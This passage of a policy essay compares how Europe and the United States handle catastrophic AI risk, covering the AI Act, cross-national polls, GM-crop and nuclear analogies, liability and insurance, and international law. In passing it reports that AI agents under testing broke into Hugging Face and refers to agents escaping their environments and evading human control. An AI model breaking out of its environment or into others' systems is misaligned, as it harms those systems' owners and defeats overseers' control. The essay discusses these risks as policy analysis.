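Criticism has also come from the right of the European Parliament. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who has long complained that the EU's privacy law is too burdensome, says that the AI Act is inadequately enforced and that companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models. Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter and works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, described this criticism to Jahangir. He also said that Virkkunen had discussed loss of control on Finnish television, and that von der Leyen's 2026 address to Parliament mentioned agents escaping from their environments and the prospect of self-improving systems. Nothing in the Commission's 2021 proposal suggested that European leaders would talk about AI this way.

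The Commission's panel of chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on ethics also published a joint statement on 16 November. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission called this an unusual step. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* sets out the statement, which argues that AI has outgrown the traditional guard rails. The advisers want safety and security to be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. They would let low-risk applications move faster, but ask for stronger testing and human oversight wherever a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

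Like the Rio Declaration, the statement gives extra weight to harms that people can't undo. But the advisers ask the EU to enforce the laws it has and protect them from "external pressures", rather than to introduce a new law, a licensing system or a pause. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it, and to depend on them less. Dependence on foreign technology is as much a commercial and strategic worry as a safety one, and people in Brussels now usually make the two arguments together.

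### Whether the Act is precautionary

The words "precautionary principle" do not appear in the AI Act. The principle appears in the environment chapter of the EU treaties, and the Act rests mainly on a different article, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to keep the single market working. Neither fact is strong evidence that the Act isn't precautionary, because EU courts have applied the principle well beyond the environment, and American law contains many precautionary rules that don't use the term.

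Ebers thinks the Act is not the risk-based law it is meant to be. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but lawmakers rarely estimated either. The Commission acknowledged that it had little solid evidence of harm from AI and relied heavily on public consultations, some of which had closed questions and suggested answers. The lists of banned and high-risk uses came from political bargaining, and the Act does not weigh a system's benefits against its dangers. A hospital may not know, for instance, whether it can use an opaque diagnostic system that is more accurate than a transparent one. The Act also does not apply to military AI, including autonomous weapons.

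He is most critical of the systemic-risk rules. The definition of systemic risk mentions the size of an impact but not its probability, so he thinks it has nothing in common with risk-based regulation.

This description is fair, but it also describes precaution fairly well. Nobody can assign a probability to loss of control, and the Commission's guidelines of 2000 reserve the precautionary principle for cases in which a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk. A law that required a probability first would exclude the dangers the principle is meant for. The Act's reason for regulating is therefore precautionary by the Commission's own standards. Ebers has a stronger point about benefits. The same guidelines require officials to compare the drawbacks of acting and not acting, and he argues that the Act's drafters did not do this properly.

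*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* reads the Act more favourably, as combining precaution with proportionality. Developers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, take the measures that the state of the art allows, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The article compares this to the rule in safety regulation that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which is closely related to the rule that nuclear operators follow for radiation. It treats the bans on biometric mass surveillance as precautionary and contrasts them with the American reliance on voluntary guidelines.

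This reading works best for high-risk uses, where engineers have some idea which measures are reasonable. For loss of control there is hardly any state of the art, so a developer could follow the best existing practice and still have little idea how much danger remained.

By Wiener and Rogers's test, the systemic-risk duties were early but only moderately strict. They took effect eleven months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and officials could enforce them within weeks of it. A developer must test and report, as under REACH, but can sell a model without anyone else first agreeing that it is safe. The power to recall a model makes the duties stricter than anything in force in California or New York, but they are much less strict than the law on GM crops, which gave Europe its reputation for precaution.

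### Britain's part

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, was the first European country whose government took AI catastrophe seriously. Its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, five months after the Commission's proposal, said the government took the long-term risk of highly general AI with the wrong goals seriously. Two years later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely. A UK government paper from the same period set out five scenarios for AI in 2030 and cautioned that frontier models could be risky without matching human abilities in every area.

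In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the EU and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models with the developers' cooperation.

British officials were among the most worried in the world about AI catastrophe, but Britain did not make rules to match. Sunak said that his government would not rush to regulate. In a policy paper earlier that year, the government had told existing regulators to regulate the uses of AI lightly and not to regulate the models themselves. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Developers had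 fewer legal duties concerning catastrophic risk in Britain than in the EU.

France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration, and about two weeks later they circulated a paper against binding rules for foundation models.

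## Whether Americans and Europeans fear AI differently

In most polls with the same question for Americans and Europeans, Americans have been more worried about AI. They are about as worried as the most worried Europeans, and much more worried than Germans or Swedes. A precautionary tradition would lead to the opposite result if it made people readier to fear new technology. But these polls are mainly about AI in general, including its effects on jobs, news and daily life. No pollster seems to have asked both Americans and Europeans in 2026 how likely AI is to cause extinction or another catastrophe.

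### Concern and excitement in 2025

The most useful comparison comes from a 2025 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". They could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited".

As Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, explain, interviewers telephoned people in nine EU countries and Britain between January and April. They reached about 1,200 adults per country, so chance alone could put each figure out by three points or so. In June, 5,023 American adults from a standing panel answered the same question, online or by phone. A separate question was whether people trusted their own country to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", which Pew put to a different group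 of 3,605 Americans in March. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) has the results:

| | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 55% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
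| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 53% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 47% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% | 68% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% | 56% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |

Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, against a median of 35% in the nine EU countries. Survey method probably doesn't explain the gap. People sometimes answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer, but Canadians answered by phone and 45% of them were mainly concerned. The few months between the European and American polls don't explain it either, because the American figure was 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

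The gap is smaller if one also counts people who were equally concerned and excited. With them included, 88% of Americans were at least as concerned as excited, compared with an EU median of 82%. Most people in both places have some worries about AI, and the difference is mainly in how many are also excited about it.

European countries differ more from one another than the typical one does from the United States. Germany and Italy are 21 points apart, and Italy is level with the United States. Age matters a great deal in some countries and hardly at all in others. In Greece, 59% of people over 50 were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States the figures were 54% and 47%, so Americans under 35 were more often mainly concerned than French or German people over 50.

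### Other polls of general unease

Polls that asked other questions have found a similar split, with Britain nearer the American side. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were typically more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or did not know whether AI was a good thing.

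Britain complicates the idea of a common European attitude to AI. The British were among the fiercest opponents of GM food, and they are now more worried about AI than most of their neighbours, although their government has made fewer rules for AI developers than the EU has. Language may be part of the reason for this worry, since American warnings about AI reach British readers without translation, but none of these polls tested that.

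Two large surveys of 37 countries, published within a week of each other in September 2026, show how much the wording matters. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighs concern, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. Pew's follow-up, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), was much gloomier, reporting worldwide pessimism about jobs and inequality.

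Despite this, both surveys found more worry in rich or Western countries. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", since wealthy countries where many people use AI daily also tended to fear more for the future (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The question asked therefore heavily affects the overall level of worry, but has less effect on the ranking of countries. Wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern, because only 16% of South Koreans and 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned in 2025.

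Attitudes may also be moving in different directions. The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. In Europe, Ipsos polls found that agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Ipsos and Pew questions are too different for their percentages to be compared directly, but neither set of polls gives any sign that Europeans are becoming more fearful than Americans.

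A person's country explains little about their opinion of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzes answers from about 42,000 people in 29 countries to questions about driverless cars, robotic surgery and whether AI would take over many human jobs. Differences between countries accounted for 5% to 7% of the variation in the answers.

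That is a small share, but it still allows large gaps between national averages. If the share is 6% and 60% of people in a typical country are worried, about two-thirds of countries should fall between 49% and 70%. The actual figures for worry about jobs are consistent with that spread, with Finland at about 43% and the United States at about 68%. Americans were also unusually uneasy about driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. So a national attitude to risk varies from one use to another, even within one technology.

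### Extinction and loss of control

General unease about AI is a poor guide to what people think about catastrophic risk. People who say AI worries them may be thinking of their jobs, and people who say they are equally excited and concerned may think there is a 5% chance of disaster and a good chance of a cure for cancer.

Many Americans take the possibility of extinction seriously. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which most Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity, and about two-thirds rated it as moderate. The second poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the two results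 don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because many people who see a moderate risk would not call it likely.

The first poll also gives a reason not to take answers about extinction at face value. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% expected extinction but left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI among their top issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded and the groups small, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to how much a voter cares about AI policy. These voters may think the danger is distant or that nothing can stop it, or some may pick the dramatic answer without much thought.

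The closest thing to a transatlantic comparison is a June 2026 survey by the British research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. GZERO Media (2026) reported that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. GZERO Media ranked countries only on that general question, so the order could be different for loss of control.

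To compare attitudes to catastrophe properly, a pollster would need at least two questions. One would measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, by asking them to estimate the chance that AI kills, say, a million people within twenty years. The other would measure how much weight they give to that risk, by fixing the chance at perhaps 1% and asking what benefits they would give up to avoid it. The concern question mixes both with hopes about the benefits, so Americans could report more concern than Europeans because they expect less from AI, even if they think disaster no more likely.

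### GM bans and concern about AI

If regulatory habits reflect a lasting public attitude, people in EU countries that banned growing GM crops under the 2015 rules should be more worried about AI than people in those that did not. Of the nine EU countries in Pew's 2025 survey, all but Spain and Sweden had banned it.

| | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Banned GM cultivation | Italy 50%, Greece 47%, Poland 37%, France 35%, Netherlands 34%, Hungary 33%, Germany 29% | 38% |
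| Did not ban it | Spain 39%, Sweden 31% | 35% |

The three-point difference is in the direction the tradition view predicts, but it depends entirely on Italy and Greece. The other five banning countries average 34%, slightly below Spain and Sweden.

This comparison is only illustrative. The control group is just two countries, Spain and Sweden, which have little in common. Spain grows most of the EU's GM maize, so its farmers had a reason to oppose a ban, while Sweden has hardly any maize to protect from insects. Governments decided the bans a decade before the survey, often for reasons of farm policy or marketing. Greeks and Italians also have the least trust in their own countries to regulate AI, which may explain their concern better than anything to do with crops.

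Public opinion about genetic engineering is a more direct comparison than the bans. Vogel reported a 1995 survey of how many people considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, and it covered five of the countries in Pew's survey.

| | Genetic engineering a serious health hazard, 1995 | Mainly concerned about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 31% |
| Germany | 57% | 29% |
| Britain | 39% | 39% |
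| France | 38% | 35% |
| United States | 21% | 50% |

The countries' ranking by fear of AI is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by fear of genetic engineering. Five countries surveyed a generation apart are too few to establish that fear of genetic engineering goes with calm about AI, but they make it implausible that Swedes and Germans have a general fear of new technology. The figures fit the selective view much better, which holds that people fear particular hazards for particular reasons. Sweden also gives a reason to be careful about inferring fear from bans, since it was the country most afraid of genetic engineering in 1995 but did not ban GM crops in 2015.

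### Public worry and official policy

Public worry is a poor predictor of what governments have done about AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. In 2025, Germans were the least concerned people in the table and Italians were as concerned as Americans, though the German and Italian governments had taken the same position. Americans are more concerned than most Europeans, but federal law does not require developers in the United States to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

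The 6% figure probably explains a good deal of this. Politicians have little to fear from voters who worry about AI but choose candidates on other grounds, and AI decided few races in the 2026 elections. Commercial interests should also have the most influence in this situation, because companies always care intensely about AI rules.

Polls of the public don't show whether officials are more or less worried than the people they govern. The best evidence would be a survey that asked legislators or regulators in Europe and the United States the same questions, but such evidence is missing. Officials' views therefore have to be inferred from their conduct, which is risky because a minister who privately fears a catastrophe may still vote with the finance ministry. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* found that American AI experts and the American public have very different expectations of AI, except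 about elections and personal relationships. Without matching answers from European experts, this cannot settle whether American and European experts disagree.

### Whether the answers measure trust

One objection to all these surveys is that people who know little about AI may be saying whether they trust the government and AI companies to handle it, rather than answering the question the pollster asked.

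Poushter and colleagues found that in each of 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of the concerned group. In Germany, the figures were 78% and 56%. The United States is not among the 19 because different groups of Americans answered the questions about excitement and trust.

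The pattern also appears across the eleven countries in the first table. The correlation between concern and trust is about −0.8, where −1 would mean concern fell in perfect step as trust rose and 0 would mean no relation. Germans have the most trust and the least concern, while Greeks and Italians have little trust and a lot of concern. On this reading, Americans worry more than Germans because fewer of them believe anyone competent is in charge.

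But Canada and Australia don't fit the pattern. About 65% of people in each trust their country to regulate AI, as many as in the Netherlands, yet 45% of Canadians and 49% of Australians are mainly concerned. Adding them weakens the correlation to about −0.5. So trust explains some of the difference between countries, but not why the English-speaking ones stand out.

Answers about trust are hard to interpret because they partly reflect party loyalty. In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the nationalist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 78% of those who did not. Wording also matters. When Pew asked people whether they trusted their *country* to regulate AI, 44% of Americans said they did. In another survey, cited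 in the AI Index and reported by dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, only 31% of Americans trusted their *government* to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed.

The objection also wrongly treats trust and belief as alternatives, since people often base their beliefs on whom they trust. Hardly anyone can inspect an AI model, so most people judge its danger by whether they trust those who say it is safe, much as European shoppers judged GM food after the mad cow scandal. An American who distrusts both the federal government and the AI companies has some reason to think an accident more likely. Distrust may therefore now be making Americans more fearful than Germans of AI, as it made Europeans more fearful than Americans of GM food.

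Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who think AI is very dangerous may doubt that any government could regulate it effectively, even one they consider generally competent. Strict rules may also reassure people, and some Europeans may be calm about AI because they think somebody is already being cautious for them. The AI Act had been law for several months when Pew conducted its survey, and 71% of Germans and 68% of the Dutch trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively.

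## Where the record on earlier technologies does not carry over to AI

Anyone who predicts how Europe or the United States will treat catastrophic AI risk from how they treated GM crops, chemicals or nuclear power is arguing by analogy. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A polity treated earlier technologies in a certain way, for example by demanding proof of safety before sale.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that led to this treatment.
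3. The polity will therefore treat AI in the same way.

Vogel and his critics disagree about the first premise. Even if Vogel were right about every case, the conclusion would still need the second premise, that AI resembles maize in whatever made a strict rule useful, enforceable or popular. AI may differ from maize in at least six such respects.

### Borders

A government that bans a GM crop gets nearly all the protection it wants, because farmers stop planting the crop and customs officers turn away shipments. A ban on an AI model would work similarly against some harms, such as bad medical advice. It would not protect the country from a system that escaped its operators' control in another country, or from a disease that someone abroad had designed with a model's help. Europeans could therefore fear an AI catastrophe far more than they ever feared GM crops and still think a national ban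 pointless.

But governments do sometimes act alone against dangers they cannot keep out. The United States banned CFC aerosols years before most countries did, although CFCs from other countries would still damage the ozone layer. Austria gave up nuclear power, but there are now Czech reactors about 50 kilometres from its border.

Each tonne of CFCs released adds to the damage, so any cut helps the ozone layer a little, whereas a single AI system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A government that acts alone can still reduce the risk from AI. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If three are American and the United States stops them all, the chance falls to 4.0%. If one is European and the EU stops it, the chance falls only to 7.8%.

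Restraint at home would therefore achieve much more in the United States than in Europe, almost the opposite of what one would expect from their reputations. The calculation assumes that nobody takes over the work of the developers that stop. This is doubtful, since European use of CFCs rose while American use fell, and researchers can move abroad more easily than chemical plants.

### Harm before release

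Europe's best-known precautionary rules apply when a company wants to sell something or plant it in a field. AI can do harm before that point. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, and a company could use its most capable model internally for months without selling it. The AI Act mainly covers models on the market, so European officials enforcing it would often act too late to prevent such harm.

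Some precautionary law does apply at earlier stages of development. In 1990, alongside its directive on releasing GM organisms, the European Community adopted another on GM microbes in laboratories and factories, which required containment to match the hazard. Nuclear regulators license a reactor before anyone builds it. AI policy has included a few similar measures, most of them American. President Biden's reporting rule applied to training, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a means of shutting a model down in place before they began training it.

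European legislators could regulate training and testing without inventing a new kind of law. But they would need inspectors inside the companies, because only the developer can see how well it has isolated a test, whereas GM crops grow in the open and reactors are hard to hide.

### Damages that nobody can pay

Americans have often relied on lawsuits where Europeans relied on regulatory approval. Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it could lose. This limit matters when the possible damage is very large. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240 billion.

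Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing such a loss, and a court could collect at most $60 billion from the developer. More testing would halve that chance but cost $500 million a year.

| | Expected yearly loss without the testing | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The developer | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |

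Society would gain more than twice what the testing costs, but the developer would lose money on it. The developer would pay for the testing only if a court could collect more than $100 billion from it. The leading developers are worth more than that on paper, but their shares would probably collapse just as the victims tried to collect. If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, there would be no court and no victims left to bring a suit, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the developer no further reason to test.

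Compulsory insurance would help in principle. An insurer that had to cover the whole $240 billion would charge at least $1.2 billion a year less if the developer did the testing, so the developer would do it. But such an insurer is hard to find. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic gave this warning in the documents for its stock market listing, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident. OpenAI had trouble buying enough cover as early as 2025, according to EconoFact, an economics website.

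Several people have proposed ways round this. Trout (2024) would make developers of the largest models join a government disaster insurance programme that charges them according to their risk. He concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that AI companies fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards because its members' own money would be at stake.

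Bullock (2026) summarises a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability for some harms and with punitive damages. Punitive damages could make a company pay, after a small accident, for the large one it had risked. In the example, no court could collect $180 billion of the loss, or an average of $1.8 billion a year. If the developer had a minor accident every five years, an extra $9 billion in damages each time would make up the difference. But if the minor accident did only $100 million of harm, those damages would be 90 times the harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten times the harm or more would rarely be constitutional.

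In 1957 US insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors, so Congress capped reactor owners' liability. The owners now share a pool of about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the modelled loss from an accident. Congress has required federal licences from the start rather than relying on the threat of lawsuits to keep reactors safe. If Americans came to see AI as more like a reactor than a website, their own precedent would be licensing.

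### Evidence

When a company tests a new medicine, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and which blood tests reveal it. They only have to find out how often the medicine causes it at a given dose, which trials can usually estimate fairly well. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why AI is harder. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people know what could happen but not how likely it is. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list what could happen. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems that let researchers count side effects.

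Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because regulators had to estimate the chance of a meltdown before any large American power reactor had had one. In 1975 a federal study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, and put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down four years later, when American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, so the estimate was probably too low. Still, engineers could list a reactor's parts and work out how each might fail. Nobody can do that for a frontier model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

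The analogy with earlier technologies is weaker for Europe in particular, because European precaution is meant to be provisional and it is unclear what would end it for AI. REACH can require a safety file because toxicologists broadly agree on which tests belong in it, and there is no similar agreement for AI. The EU relaxed its rules on gene-edited plants after decades of reassuring assessments of GM crops. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and a clean record for one model is only weak evidence about the next.

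Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who co-wrote both papers, thinks officials could price AI catastrophe much as they price terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had almost no data on large terrorist attacks. A 2002 law created a programme in which the federal government shares the largest losses with them. Since 2017 the Treasury has required most insurers in the programme to answer a yearly "data call", which includes estimating their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack.

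The 2024 data call described a car bomb with radioactive caesium in central Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day and wind. The 2026 data call described terrorists crashing a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar programme for AI catastrophes.

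The theory in *Dark Speculation* sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can estimate them. Expected yearly loss is the number of events expected in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. If AI agents cause two break-ins a year at $50 million each, an analyst who uses only past events would estimate a yearly loss of $100 million. If a scenario team then describes an attack on a power grid, and underwriters give it a 1% yearly chance and a loss of $100 billion, the estimate rises to $1.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is.

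The 2026 article responds to the complaint that the exercise would feed panic. It argues that underwriters would probably give little weight to the least plausible stories, which would calm some fears. It acknowledges that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, so the exercise could grow beyond what it is modeled on.

A more basic problem is that the terrorism data call, as they describe it, collects insurers' estimates of how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. For AI, the disputed number is the probability. In the earlier worked example, agreeing on the loss would fix the breakeven probability at 1%, but would not show whether the true probability is above or below that. The full theory does require underwriters to estimate probabilities, though it is hard to see what they would base them on. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens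 to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, even with a steady supply of real attacks to learn from. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a market version, in which investors would bear part of the risk through catastrophe bonds and developers with better safety practices would pay less. That also depends on someone being able to score safety.

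If any of this worked, it would also weaken the case for precaution under the European Commission's guidelines, because the risk would then be measurable.

### Rivalry and the war in Iraq

With GM crops, it was clear which choice was cautious. With AI, precaution can be used to argue both that developers should slow down, because they might lose control of a system, and that they should hurry, because a hostile country might build it first.

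The United States has already used precautionary reasoning in this second way. In September 2002 the Bush administration adopted a security strategy of striking at threats early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy attack. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) call this the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. President Bush warned that waiting for threats to materialise would mean waiting too long, and they compare this with a remark from the same year by Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down.

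The administration also reversed the burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement would have done for chemicals. In December 2002 the White House press secretary said that Saddam Hussein had to prove Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Hussein could hardly have done so. Disclosing some weapons would have made American officials suspect more, and they took his denials for obstruction. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and in January 2005 the Americans gave up looking for the weapons. Stern and Wiener call the war a serious false positive. They think a false negative helped cause it, because intelligence agencies that had missed the 2001 attacks were determined not to underestimate a threat again.

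Europeans, meanwhile, asked for evidence. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the United Nations whether there were new findings and whether the threat assessment justified such a risk. American officials were asking Europe much the same questions about hormone-treated beef. Britain sided with the United States, and an essay in the London Review of Books (2004) restated Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war as an argument from the precautionary principle. The French economist Olivier Godard objected that the war did not fit the European Commission's more careful version of the principle. Stern and Wiener agree, but reply that it fits the more aggressive versions. The Cato Institute's *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008) extends the point to American defence policy in general.

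Wars may be a poor guide to how governments regulate products such as maize, because generals and food regulators have different habits. They are more relevant to AI, which both security officials and product regulators now handle. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used a national security power and published no evidence of harm, much as Stern and Wiener would have predicted. A developer that had to prove a model harmless would also face one of the difficulties Iraq faced, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out.

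Rivals can still agree to restraint. In 1963, in the middle of an arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests. Stern and Wiener would require security officials to do what environmental regulators already do, which is to compare the risks a measure would create with those it would reduce and submit the analysis for review. An American official who called for faster AI development in the name of precaution would then have to estimate the added chance of an accident. Without such a rule, a forecaster cannot predict what a polity will do about AI from knowing that it is precautionary, because that depends on which disaster its leaders fear most.

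### Warnings from inside the industry

In the GM dispute, the companies said their products were safe, and environmental groups, consumer groups and some scientists disagreed. Europeans who had lost faith in official reassurance after mad cow disease could direct their distrust at those who called the products safe. With AI, the companies offer less reassurance. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

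A company's warning about its own product should be more convincing than an opponent's, but only if giving it is against the company's interests. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If she believes that companies would issue such warnings 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to about 31%. If she suspects that they would issue them 60% of the time even when the danger isn't real, to make their products sound powerful or to bring in rules that small rivals can't afford, it should rise only to about 13%. In Paris, Vice President Vance raised the suspicion about rules, which may explain why developers' frequent talk of extinction has had so little effect on voters.

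Warnings in investor disclosures are even weaker evidence. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose what could go wrong, and their lawyers list nearly everything, so Anthropic's remark about its insurance is not an admission that the company expects harm.

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists, worried about their own experiments, called for a voluntary pause in some kinds of genetic engineering. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safeguards, and the US government turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar suggests that American officials will act early on an unproven danger when the experts closest to it ask them to. But unlike AI companies, the biologists were mostly academics without a product to sell, so they could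 pause without losing a market.

Developers' warnings may matter most in lawsuits that depend on whether a harm was foreseeable. A seed company could say it had never expected trouble, but an AI developer that has published essays about losing control of its systems cannot easily say so. A company that warns the public is creating evidence against itself, so some may warn less as lawsuits increase.

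### A duty under international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that every state already has a legal duty to act. If that is right, the comparison between Europe and the United States matters less.

The three professors begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It appears in treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take precautions against marine pollution from greenhouse gases without waiting for scientific certainty. Courts have extended the principle from the environment to health, and the professors see no reason to leave out AI. They think experts' alarm about AI is enough to trigger it, and cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe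 at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The second half of the argument is about the right to life, which is in the main human rights treaties. States must avoid killing people and must also protect them from foreseeable threats. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of these treaties, has considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, and has applied this to rubbish tips and reservoirs. The threat doesn't have to come from a person, and a state can be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI against the risk of extinction. On this reading, a government could not use its regulatory tradition as an excuse, and its duty would extend to foreigners,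 whom a ban on a GM crop was never meant to protect.

Most of the difficulties appear in the article itself, often in footnotes. In the dispute over GM crops in Europe, the WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Human rights law binds states and not companies, so developers would have duties only if governments imposed them. The article also leaves open what form regulation should take, so a government could argue that a disclosure law like California's was enough.

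Other parts of the argument are weaker than the paper suggests. It treats President Biden's 2023 order as if it dealt only with matters such as fraud, cybersecurity and jobs, but the order also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control. The paper relies on the 2005 version of Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, though by 2024 he doubted that AI met all the conditions for such strictness. It also quotes a statement that developers can deal with AI's risks only at the design stage, and concludes from it that governments should withhold permission to *sell* unsafe systems, but that would not have prevented the July break-in.

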